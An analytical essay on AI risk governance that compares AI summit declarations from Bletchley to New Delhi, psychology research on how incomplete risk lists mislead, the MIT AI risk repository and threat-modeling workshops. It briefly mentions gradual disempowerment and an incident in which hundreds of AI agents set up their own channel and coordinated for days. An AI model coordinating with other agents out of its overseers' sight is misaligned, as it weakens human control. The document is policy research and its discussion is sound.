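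*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a combined measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data on how harms combine, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole financial system. A government could start smaller, by switching off an AI system for a day to see whether staff can still do the work, or by recording how often officials overrule the system and what happens when they do. Neither test would prove or disprove gradual disempowerment, but both would show whether people can still realistically take back control.

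Critics also doubt that institutions could do anything about structural risks even if they measured them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reply that regulation and legal liability can change companies' incentives, which might have helped at Uber. As an example of cooperation between countries, they cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. These tools require many parties to agree, so governments are better placed to use them than a company's safety team.

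A harder question is which losses of human control are bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI that reliably does what people want could be less selfish and more competent than human decision-makers, and that refusing to hand it control might be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues make it a research priority to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Until somebody can do this reliably, a government that tries to prevent every loss of human control will also deprive people of AI that would help them.

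## The case for putting benefits and access first

In much of the world, people have too little access to useful AI to worry about depending on it. Supporters of the fifth view consider lacking AI a harm in itself. Many also think that an agenda built around the dangers of the most advanced models suits the countries that own those models. France drew on this view when it hosted the international AI summit in February 2025, as did India when it hosted in February 2026.

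### Going without AI as a harm

IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, makes the fullest statement of this case in its background note for the New Delhi summit. A few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and advanced models. They build systems around their own languages and circumstances, so indigenous languages are largely absent from AI and billions of people get tools that fit them badly. India hopes that AI will let developing countries skip stages of development that richer countries went through. If AI stays concentrated, it could instead leave those countries further behind.

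The gap in AI use between richer and developing countries is real but not enormous. Diplomatist (2026), a magazine on international affairs, reports that 24.7% of people in the Global North used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures don't show whether using AI made people better off.

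The difference between missing a benefit and suffering a harm matters less to a government deciding where to spend money than it does in law. A patient who dies because her clinic lacks diagnostic software has lost as much as one who dies because the software was wrong. However, this argument works only if the software would have helped, and the evidence for that is patchy. India's summit launched the Global AI Impact Commons, a public collection of AI projects that have already brought measurable benefits. One entry is Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that African countries with similar legal systems are now trying out. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, suggests that the Commons should also record projects that failed or hurt their users. If it records only successes, officials will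 overestimate what people lose when they don't have these tools.

India's note also makes the less familiar argument that access to safety is unequal. Regulators in poorer countries often lack the tools to test a model before people use it, or to check it for bias afterwards. The note warns of a two-tier world in which only technologically advanced regions can oversee AI properly. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to want both more AI and more safety testing.

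### Whose interests a risk agenda serves

The suspicion about motives was influential in France. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, a report by the French government's AI commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier models as hype. The commission suggested that talk of these risks helped justify barriers to entry, which would concentrate AI in already dominant, mostly American companies. AlgorithmWatch, a European civil society group, makes a related charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. It contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives of the 1950s, who responded to evidence against their product by asking for more research.

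The claim that talk of AI danger serves large companies has some merit, because safety rules cost money and a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a small one. But a rule can favour big companies and still be necessary, as with clinical trials for new drugs. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, also preferred to emphasise opportunity. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he was there "to talk about AI opportunity" and warned against excessive regulation, as Hersey (2025) reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*. If talk of danger mainly served the leading AI companies, one would expect their government to have defended it.

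The hosts also had an economic interest in promoting AI, though that doesn't make the access argument wrong. France announced more than €109 billion of investment at its summit. India's Press Information Bureau expected the New Delhi event to help make the country "a global hub for AI innovation and deployment", and the event brought more than $200 billion in investment announcements.

An agenda focused on benefits can also leave out the harms of providing them. Much of the investment announced in New Delhi will go into data centres, which need water for cooling. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres a year by 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. Most of these centres are in Mumbai, Delhi, Chennai and other cities already short of water. The summit declaration acknowledges AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but the principles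 it endorses for dealing with them are voluntary.

### How a host shapes the agenda

A summit's host first decides what the meeting is for. Britain convened the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). France put Anne Bouverot, who had led the sceptical AI commission, in charge of its 2025 summit.

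The summit was called the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, the AI Action Summit in Paris, and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In an interview quoted by Tech Policy Press, Bouverot said that a focus on safety tends to "prevent people from being on the front foot". She also wanted to show that, after two summits, governments were doing more than meeting for the sake of it.

The host then divides the subject into tracks. In a note to other European governments, circulated as the Council of the EU's *AI Action Summit* (2024), France described a plan with five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Each had an envoy who worked with groups from government, business, universities and civil society, and an international steering committee followed the process. The input was broad, but the choice of tracks had already determined how much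 room each subject would get. Safety, once the reason for the event, was now part of the trust track. The note listed misinformation, discrimination, malicious use and a widening digital divide among AI's risks, but not loss of control.

A larger summit gives more countries a voice but makes agreement harder. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the 100 people invited to Bletchley with the more than 1,000 who came to Paris from over 100 countries. New Delhi drew about 600,000 people in person.

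Finally, officials negotiate a text. For the Paris summit, the European Commission showed drafts to EU governments on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. It submitted a final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). By then most of the framing was complete, so a government that wanted a section on biological weapons would have had to fit it into a statement about inclusion and sustainability.

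### The four texts compared

The table compares four documents: *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023); the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which is the leaders' text from the second summit; the final Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025); and the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026).

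| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU | Ten countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 listed countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Risks named | Misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation, bias, privacy | A "broad range of risks", with no list | Risks to information integrity | None |
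| Other concerns | Digital divide, human rights | Digital divides, human rights, privacy, environment | Inequality, market concentration, energy use, jobs, human rights | Affordable access, skills, energy use, security of AI systems |
| Dropped since the previous text | (first summit) | Misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation, bias | Privacy, safety institutes | Information integrity, human rights, gender equality, market concentration |
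| Groups mentioned | Developing countries | All states, with a call for gender and linguistic diversity | Developing countries, workers, consumers | All sections of society, workers, public officials |
| Main commitments | Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks; develop national policies based on risk | Create or expand safety institutes and connect them | Platform for public interest AI; observatories for energy and jobs; a UN scientific panel | Voluntary charter, shared collections of tools and projects, research network, training guides |

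Singh and colleagues report that the New Delhi declaration does not mention safety. They are right, and the words "safe" and "risk" do not appear either. They count 15 references to safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in Seoul and six in Paris. The Paris count is generous, because two of the six are the word "safe" and another is part of the Bletchley summit's name.

Word counts can mislead, though, because the Seoul leaders' declaration names none of the specific dangers on the Bletchley list, yet the Seoul summit produced the most measures for dealing with them. Leaders backed an international network of safety institutes, and sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for frontier AI. Ministers issued their own statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, on guarding against "the full spectrum of AI risks". Governments also agreed to work out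 the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

Access has been on the agenda since the first summit, at Bletchley, where governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity and close the digital divide. They also described bias, privacy and fairness as critically important. But they limited their plan for joint action to the risks of frontier AI. Developing countries could reasonably conclude that their concerns had been acknowledged and then set aside.

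More surprisingly, the New Delhi declaration lost the ordinary harms as well as the catastrophic ones when it moved from danger to benefit. India's own background note discusses gender bias, job losses and the exclusion of indigenous communities, but the declaration mentions none of these. It calls for reskilling without mentioning that anyone might lose a job, and offers AI that will "uplift all sections of society" without naming any that AI might hurt.

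### What changed in the drafts

The Paris text was more ambitious in December 2024. *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) described a draft that anticipated an international consensus on AI governance and a new global forum, with contributions from the network of safety institutes. An early draft also promised "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final statement, governments merely "note" those commitments and do not mention the network of safety institutes.

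By 4 February, negotiators had lowered their ambitions on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance as well as safety, according to Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*. Catastrophic and social risks both lost ground, probably because it is hard to get firm promises of any kind from more than 50 governments. This counts against the idea that France simply swapped one for the other.

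Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January whose wording is almost identical to the final statement, so the important cuts came earlier. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy from 7 February, mentions work towards a "mapping" of existing AI governance, whereas both the leaked draft and the final statement only take note of discussions elsewhere. A footnote in the Council's copy also restricts the statement to civilian AI, in line with earlier summits, so military AI was deliberately excluded.

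Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

Both countries came back to endorse the declaration from India's summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft from just over a week before the summit that is nearly the same as the final text. By then, the track that the background note called "Safe and Trusted AI" had become "Secure and Trusted AI". China and Russia also endorsed the declaration, and Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries, presumably because more joined after the first list. They see this as proof that a developing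 country can set the terms of a global discussion about technology. That is an achievement, but the declaration requires very little of anyone. Its initiatives are voluntary, and for most of them governments only "take note". It also leaves out human rights and gender equality and names no risks, which gave every government less to object to.

### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

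As the summits turned towards benefits, the main scientific report they had commissioned focused more on frontier AI. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published shortly before the Paris summit, covered the labour market, the global divide in AI research and development, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright under systemic risks. The second edition, from February 2026, has only two topics under that heading. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes them as disruption of the labour market and risks to human autonomy, including a tendency to trust AI's output too readily. The divide between countries, the main concern of the access camp, no longer has its own section.

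Trowers & Hamlins point out that the report now focuses more narrowly on emerging risks. This focus fits the report's mandate from Bletchley better than the first edition's did, because governments there had asked for a shared understanding of frontier risks in particular. The experts who wrote the report had editorial independence, so the change is not evidence of what India or any other host wanted. It also makes practical sense to leave the broader subjects to others, provided someone takes them on.

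The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, after governments in Paris had reaffirmed their commitment to starting it. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not government representatives, and their role is advisory. The panel's job is to publish an annual summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which informs a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all UN members. Its remit is broad enough to include both catastrophic risks and the digital divide, but excludes military AI.

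Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the series in Geneva in 2027. At the New Delhi summit, the United States restated its strong opposition to any global governance of AI, and Singh and colleagues see little appetite among the leading AI powers for a global watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. They suggest that Switzerland could instead work on agreed standards for trustworthy AI, and explore setting up an international scientific institution to audit models for countries and small companies that cannot afford to do it themselves. The second idea would suit both camps unusually well, because it treats safety testing as something people need access to.

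### Two complaints about the summits

Many safety researchers think the Paris summit took away the forum for discussing catastrophic risk. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the leaked statement was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Banners at the venue promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and the programme had no session for companies to report on the promises they made in Seoul, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Presentations on safety frameworks and security threats took place in hotels around the city.

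The complaint is mostly fair. Many people still discussed catastrophic risk in and around Paris, and CSIS found the side events lively, but side events cannot commit a government to anything. Bletchley and Seoul had brought together the governments and companies that could act on these risks and asked them for specific promises. Once "clear monitoring" was dropped from the draft, no summit was responsible for checking whether they had kept those promises. Leaving frontier risks out of the Paris statement was a deliberate exclusion by the test for blind spots, because the hosts knew about the risks and other bodies were studying them. The lack of follow-up on the earlier promises comes closer to being a blind spot.

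Digital rights and civil society groups complain instead that social harms were never central at any of the summits. Claire Fernandez, who heads the digital rights network EDRi, told Hersey that the Paris summit ignored the damage AI does to people and the environment, locally and worldwide. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* also found that discussion of current harms was muted. Governments in Paris agreed to set up observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed the reference to information integrity but noted that it came with no concrete measures.

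The texts support this complaint even more clearly than the first. Catastrophic risk was the central topic of one summit and received most of the practical commitments at the next. The Bletchley declaration mentioned bias, privacy and discrimination but included no plan to address them, and by New Delhi they had been dropped. An observatory can at least produce evidence, which the study of slow harms badly needs, but it does not help people already treated unfairly by an algorithm.

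The hosts have answered both camps. Bouverot dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was no evidence. Supporters of her Paris summit saw it as a useful correction, and an article on the trade and development site eTrade for all calls it a success that clarified the debate by turning it towards innovation and the public good. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers in New Delhi, was more conciliatory. In Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*, he insisted that the safety of frontier models remained "on the table" and cited a working group on safe and trusted AI led by Brazil and Japan. But he argued that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley because "the worst has not come true".

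This last reply is weak because a catastrophe that has not happened in two years may still be likely enough to prepare for. Britain could have used a similar argument in 2019 to defend its neglect of coronaviruses. The working group's results were also modest. It had planned a global governance framework and a shared collection of testing tools, but the declaration included only the tools and a voluntary guidance note.

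The hosts' better reply is that the safety field had left out most of the world. No country from Africa, Latin America or South Asia endorsed the Seoul leaders' declaration. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, conceded that AI safety "has not done a good job" of bringing in the Global South. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, thinks mainstream safety discussions have neglected the expertise and circumstances of these countries. She and her partners planned to use the New Delhi summit to launch a research network on AI safety in the Global South. People in those countries would suffer as much as anyone from a biological attack or an uncontrolled AI system, and might have fewer means of recovering.

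The New Delhi summit also produced a commitment that could help people on every side of the debate. Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, agreed to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. India wanted the usage data to plan training for workers. Researchers could also use it to look for growing dependence on AI or the gradual loss of certain jobs. Better tests in more languages might catch failures that tests in English would miss.

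Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School and her co-authors have proposed that a core group of leading AI countries and companies deal with the safety of advanced AI, while a larger group works on how AI can serve the public. She doubts that an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that develops no advanced AI, and she is probably right. Under this plan, however, most developing countries would have no say over the dangers they share, which was their complaint about the early summits. The core group could partly address that complaint by publishing its findings and giving other countries the tools to check them.

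## Do lists hide what they leave out?

Each of the five views would lead to a different list of AI risks, and every list would leave something out. The omissions may not matter much, since an official who works from a list of three dangers presumably knows that there are others and can keep them in mind. Psychologists began testing this assumption in the 1970s with a much simpler problem, a car that will not start.

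### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system could fail. It starts with the failure and divides the possible causes into branches, then smaller branches. One such tree shows how radioactive waste might escape from a salt mine, with branches for accidental drilling, volcanoes and meteorites. Somebody has to decide which branches to include. In *Fault Trees*, a 1978 study reprinted in a 2012 collection, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested what happens when some are missing.

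*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which college students saw one of three versions of a tree showing why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief by other people. A seventh branch, "All Other Problems", had no details. The full tree went to 93 students, while 29 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All three groups read a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". They then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause.

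Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems. Students who saw a tree without the first three of those branches should have put the whole 46.8% under "all other problems" if they had kept the missing causes in mind, but they put 14% there.

| Who made the estimates | Branches removed | "All other problems" with the full tree | What it should have become | What people estimated |
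|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% in the first group of students. The same thing happened in a second study, where people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start in the first place. This may be the more worrying finding for institutions, because it suggests that a short list could lead officials to underestimate the total danger as well as misjudge what it consists of.

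The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. That slightly overstates their insensitivity, because they moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. But there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, so some of the difference could be chance. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust enough. Inviting experts to a risk workshop should therefore reduce the problem but won't eliminate it.

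### Whether the students were wrong

Slovic and colleagues compared the groups' estimates with one another but not with breakdown records. When shown the full tree, the mechanics attributed 41% of failures to the battery, while the students attributed 26% to it, so at least one group's estimate was far from correct. The experiment shows that the diagram changed people's estimates, but not that the full tree made them accurate.

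The students may also have been reasoning sensibly. Anyone who draws a diagram of why cars fail to start would normally include the main causes, so leaving a cause out is some evidence that it is rare. Readers of a national risk register probably assume, in a similar way, that the officials who wrote it included the main risks.

That inference works only if the author left things out because they were unlikely or unimportant. Many AI lists are short for other reasons. OpenAI moved self-copying models to its second tier because its threat models were not mature, and Britain's register leaves chronic risks to a separate document, so neither omission is a sign of low risk.

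Experts' omissions also follow patterns. Slovic and colleagues collected examples of dangers that experts had missed or misjudged, including several that involved interactions or slow damage. A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because nobody had separated their electrical cables. People had long counted mining accidents among the harms of coal power, but they were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems. If the experts who list AI risks make similar omissions, they will tend to miss the slow and structural risks that the fourth view emphasises.

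### Why detail adds weight

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for one possibility and s(B) is the support for the alternative, then:

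judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A broad category usually brings less to mind than a list of its parts does. Replacing the category with its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, therefore tends to increase the category's support.

Suppose an official is estimating what will cause a hospital's next serious AI incident. In her mind, a cyberattack has a support of 6 and "any other cause" has a support of 4, so she will judge the chance of another cause to be 4 / (6 + 4), or 40%. A colleague then replaces "any other cause" with three specific ones: a wrong diagnosis (support of 4), leaked records (3), and a supplier's outage (2). Their support totals 9, so she now puts the chance of a cause other than a cyberattack at 9 / (6 + 9), or 60%. Her estimate for a cyberattack has dropped from 60% to 40%, although nothing about the hospital has changed.

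The theory also predicts that if people judge several causes separately, their answers can add up to more than 100%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions. The excess was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, so an institution might get better answers by asking how many of the next 100 incidents would have a given cause. This is unlikely to solve the problem completely, because the students in the car experiment were already estimating frequencies.

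The formula implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them will add up to exactly 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, and proposed an extension of the theory. Their results make the size of the effect harder to predict, but vague categories are still a concern.

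Unpacking can also make a risk seem larger than it is. Slovic and colleagues recount how biologists warned the public in the 1970s about remote dangers from recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and leading scientists soon regretted raising the subject. Similarly, if a company writes a ten-page threat model for biological weapons and one line about job losses, its staff may think the weapons are more likely partly because they have read more about them. A longer list would not correct this bias unless its entries were about equally detailed.

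### Merging 74 lists of AI risks

One way to find missing branches is to compare many people's trees. *The AI risk repository*, a project led by researchers at MIT, does this for AI in four steps:

1. In April 2024 the researchers searched academic and preprint databases. They also followed citations and consulted experts, which gave them 17,288 documents in all. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices to put the most promising ones first, and kept 43.
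2. By December 2025, experts and other readers had suggested another 122 documents. The researchers accepted 31, for a total of 74.
3. They copied out the risks in each document, keeping as close as they could to the original wording. This produced 1,725 entries, some of which overlap.
4. They chose an existing taxonomy, tried to sort the risks with it, and revised its categories until all the relevant risks fitted.

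The researchers carried out the last step twice because some documents described the causes of risks and others described the resulting harms. The first result, the Causal Taxonomy, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it happens before or after deployment. If someone uses a chatbot to write fake news, for instance, the risk is classified as human, intentional and post-deployment. This is the most common combination, with 18% of the risks.

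The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains contain 24 subdomains, such as fraud or environmental harm. The researchers started with the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, but many of the risks they had collected did not fit it. Those that most often did not fit involved failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or weak governance. Comparison with other lists thus revealed large gaps even in a carefully prepared taxonomy.

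### Calculating coverage

The repository's researchers measure each document's coverage, which is the share of a reference set of risks, here the 24 subdomains, that it mentions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and colleagues, mentions 16 of them, or 67%. The first version of the repository had 23 subdomains, and the same 16 gave a coverage of 70%, the highest score at the time. The score fell because the researchers added a subdomain for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another.

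| Measure | First version, August 2024 | Latest version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 43 | 74 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Average coverage | 34% | About 33% (8 of 24) |
| Best coverage | 70% | 83% (20 of 24) |
| Risks placed before deployment | 10% | 13% |
| Risks placed after deployment | 65% | 62% |

When the project began, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, publicised the finding that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks. The most thorough document now misses 17%, but the average has barely changed. The documents added since 2024 are slightly broader, covering about nine subdomains each.

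The remaining quarter of the risks either span both stages or have no clear timing. Only 13% of the entries are placed before deployment, and that small share deserves some attention because Britain's AI minister told Parliament that the AI agent incidents of summer 2026 all arose in testing or development. However, the share of entries doesn't measure how much of the danger, or of anyone's effort, belongs to that stage.

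Coverage also depends on how finely the reference set divides the subject. Gabriel and colleagues mention all seven domains, so their coverage by domain would be 100%. The average document covers 67% of the domains but only a third of the subdomains. Both figures are correct, so an institution could choose whichever suited it.

A low score can mean that a document is specialised. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, covers only one of the 24 subdomains, which ties it for the lowest score among documents with at least one risk the researchers could classify. But it is also one of only five documents that mention multi-agent risks, and much of the repository's explanation of the subject comes from it. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 covers 11 subdomains, or 46%, but that doesn't mean its analysis is less than half as good as it should be.

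### What about 1,000 governance documents mention

A related project applies the same subdomains to laws, standards and other official texts from AGORA, an archive kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In the pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then mapped more than 950 documents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map* uses a March 2026 snapshot of the archive containing just over 1,000 documents.

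A language model rated how well each document covered each subdomain. MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the most widely covered subdomains were:

- attacks on AI systems and their security weaknesses
- failures of governance
- lack of capability or robustness
- loss of privacy
- lack of transparency

The least covered were:

- AI welfare and rights
- multi-agent risks
- the economic and cultural devaluation of human work
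- concentration of power
- environmental harm

The first two of these subjects are also rare in researchers' lists. AI welfare appears in only 3% of the repository's documents, and multi-agent risks in 7%. The other three appear more often, with concentrated power in 41% of documents, environmental harm in 38% and the devaluation of human work in 32%. Security weaknesses appear in 34%, fewer than concentrated power, but they are among the subjects that governance documents cover most. Slow and structural risks seem more likely to appear in an academic's list than in an official text.

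This comparison calls for caution. Most of the documents in AGORA are American, most are federal, and many are proposals that may never become law. The language model also tended to overrate coverage when a document used governance vocabulary. An earlier edition, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model's interpretation of "governance failure" was too poor for anyone to rely on that risk's high ranking. The researchers are still validating the ratings systematically, and six test documents are too few to settle how accurate the ratings are.

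Some of the gaps also have a legal explanation. AGORA collects texts that directly and substantively address AI. A government might deal with concentrated economic power through competition law, or with a data centre's water use through environmental law, without mentioning AI in either. By the test for blind spots, such a risk would be missing from one list, but someone would still be responsible for it. Someone would have to read those other laws to check whether they work for AI, and could use a coverage score to decide where to start.

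### Gaps that a merged list inherits

The repository can include only risks that already appear in suitable documents. The researchers excluded texts in languages other than English, book chapters, and documents about a single category of risk, sector or location. They did this partly for practical reasons and partly because they wanted broad classifications, which a specialist list of medical AI risks would do little to inform. A danger that only nurses or farmers had noticed might therefore never have reached the repository. Nearly all of the 74 documents (93%) appeared after 2020, and many cite or build on one another, so they are not fully independent searches for risks.

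In August 2024, a document could have scored 100% for coverage without mentioning multi-agent risks. Two years later, hundreds of AI agents set up their own channel and coordinated for several days. The best current document's score of 83% is likewise a share of the risks that researchers have listed so far, and nobody knows what share of all AI risks that is. Readers could easily make the same mistake as the students with the car and assume that the list is nearly complete.

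Even so, the objection applies more to treating the repository as complete than to using it. The merged list has more branches than any of its source documents. It is also easier to correct than most institutions' own lists, since anyone can suggest another document through a public form and the researchers review suggestions twice a year.

### Mentions and attention

Coverage counts a full chapter and a single sentence equally. Counting every entry gives more weight to subjects that authors divide finely. The choice of measure can change which subject looks more prominent. In the repository, toxic content accounts for more of the entries than cyberattacks and weapons (8% versus 5%) but appears in fewer of the documents (33% versus 60%). Copied model cards similarly distorted the percentages in the AI Model Risk Catalog.

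A policy can also mention a risk without requiring any action on it. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* tries to measure this difference by scoring policies on what they require. A policy gets the top score of 3 for a risk if it tries to establish enforceable provisions. Nearly all of the 3s went to two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. No voluntary framework or company policy scored 3 on any subcategory, even when it dealt with the risk in substance.

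That scale is more informative than a count of mentions, but it mostly measures intent, not results. OpenAI paused work on Astra because of its framework, even though the framework is only a company policy. An enforceable law might have less effect if nobody enforced it. A better measure of attention would include money spent, tests run and staff assigned. Institutions rarely publish these figures for each risk, which is partly why researchers count words instead.

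### Whether long lists dilute priorities

A database of 1,725 entries will not persuade people who want short lists because attention is scarce. It records no likelihoods or severities, and its creators acknowledge that someone still has to decide which risks matter most. Its length also makes it awkward to use. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that the taxonomy comes as spreadsheets and lacks a machine-readable format that would let different compliance tools share it.

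A long list can set priorities by accident, too. The repository divides failures of AI systems into six subdomains and misinformation into two. If a manager spent an hour on each subdomain, AI failures would get three times as much attention as misinformation because of how the researchers had divided the subject. Support theory suggests that the finer division could also make AI failures seem more likely.

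These are good reasons not to use the repository as a plan of work, but a safety team can still use it to check a shorter list. The researchers recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, and a team could go through them in an afternoon. For each subdomain missing from its framework, the team could write down why it left the risk out and who else is responsible for it. OpenAI did part of this for persuasion when it named the policies that would cover that risk instead.

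The students in the car experiment had a branch called "All Other Problems" and a warning that the tree was probably incomplete, and they still underestimated what was missing. That is a reason to write down specific exclusions instead of a general promise to watch for other risks. No experiment has yet tested whether writing down exclusions would change the decisions of people who manage AI risks.

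## Do workshops and scenario exercises widen the view?

An institution that thinks its list of AI risks is too short can invite more people to help write it, as companies do in threat-modeling workshops, or ask people to imagine a future in which something has gone wrong, as governments do when they rehearse emergencies. Either approach can bring out knowledge that officials lack. But people in a workshop often discuss what they all already know, and one vivid scenario can draw attention away from other possible futures.

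### Why groups repeat what everyone knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president, each described by 16 facts. Candidate A was the strongest, with eight good points to each rival's four. In one version of the experiment, every student read all the facts. In two others, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. Each group still had all eight good points between them, so the students could have discovered that A was the best candidate by sharing what they had read.

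The groups rarely pooled what their members knew. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose candidate A, but when his good points were split among the members, only 18% did. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, because people can see the best option only when they combine what they know.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons for the failure. People tend to argue for the option they already prefer, and a group is more likely to hear a fact that several members know. Suppose four people attend a workshop on AI risks, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know. If only one of them, a nurse, knows that hospital staff have stopped checking an AI system's advice, the group has a 30% chance of hearing about it. If all four know about a recent cyberattack, the group has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of hearing about it, even if it is no more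 important.

Later experiments suggest that a group most needs facts like the nurse's, which only one member knows. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked mostly about facts all three members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. *Quality of group decisions by board members* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, which found that groups often fail to share what their specialists know.

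People with low status can earn respect by repeating what others accept, and they risk losing it by raising something unfamiliar. A patient or a data labeller at a table of AI researchers could easily be in that position, so inviting them may not alone add much to the discussion.

One remedy is to have somebody argue against whatever the group favours. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict than groups that talked freely. The benefit may shrink when the important facts are more thoroughly hidden.

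Unlike participants in these experiments, people in a risk workshop don't have to agree on one answer, so they can list the nurse's concern next to the cyberattack. The bias probably does more damage later, when the group decides which risks deserve a threat model or a place on the register. An organiser could reduce it with little effort by asking participants to write their own lists before anyone speaks.

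### Which harms different people name

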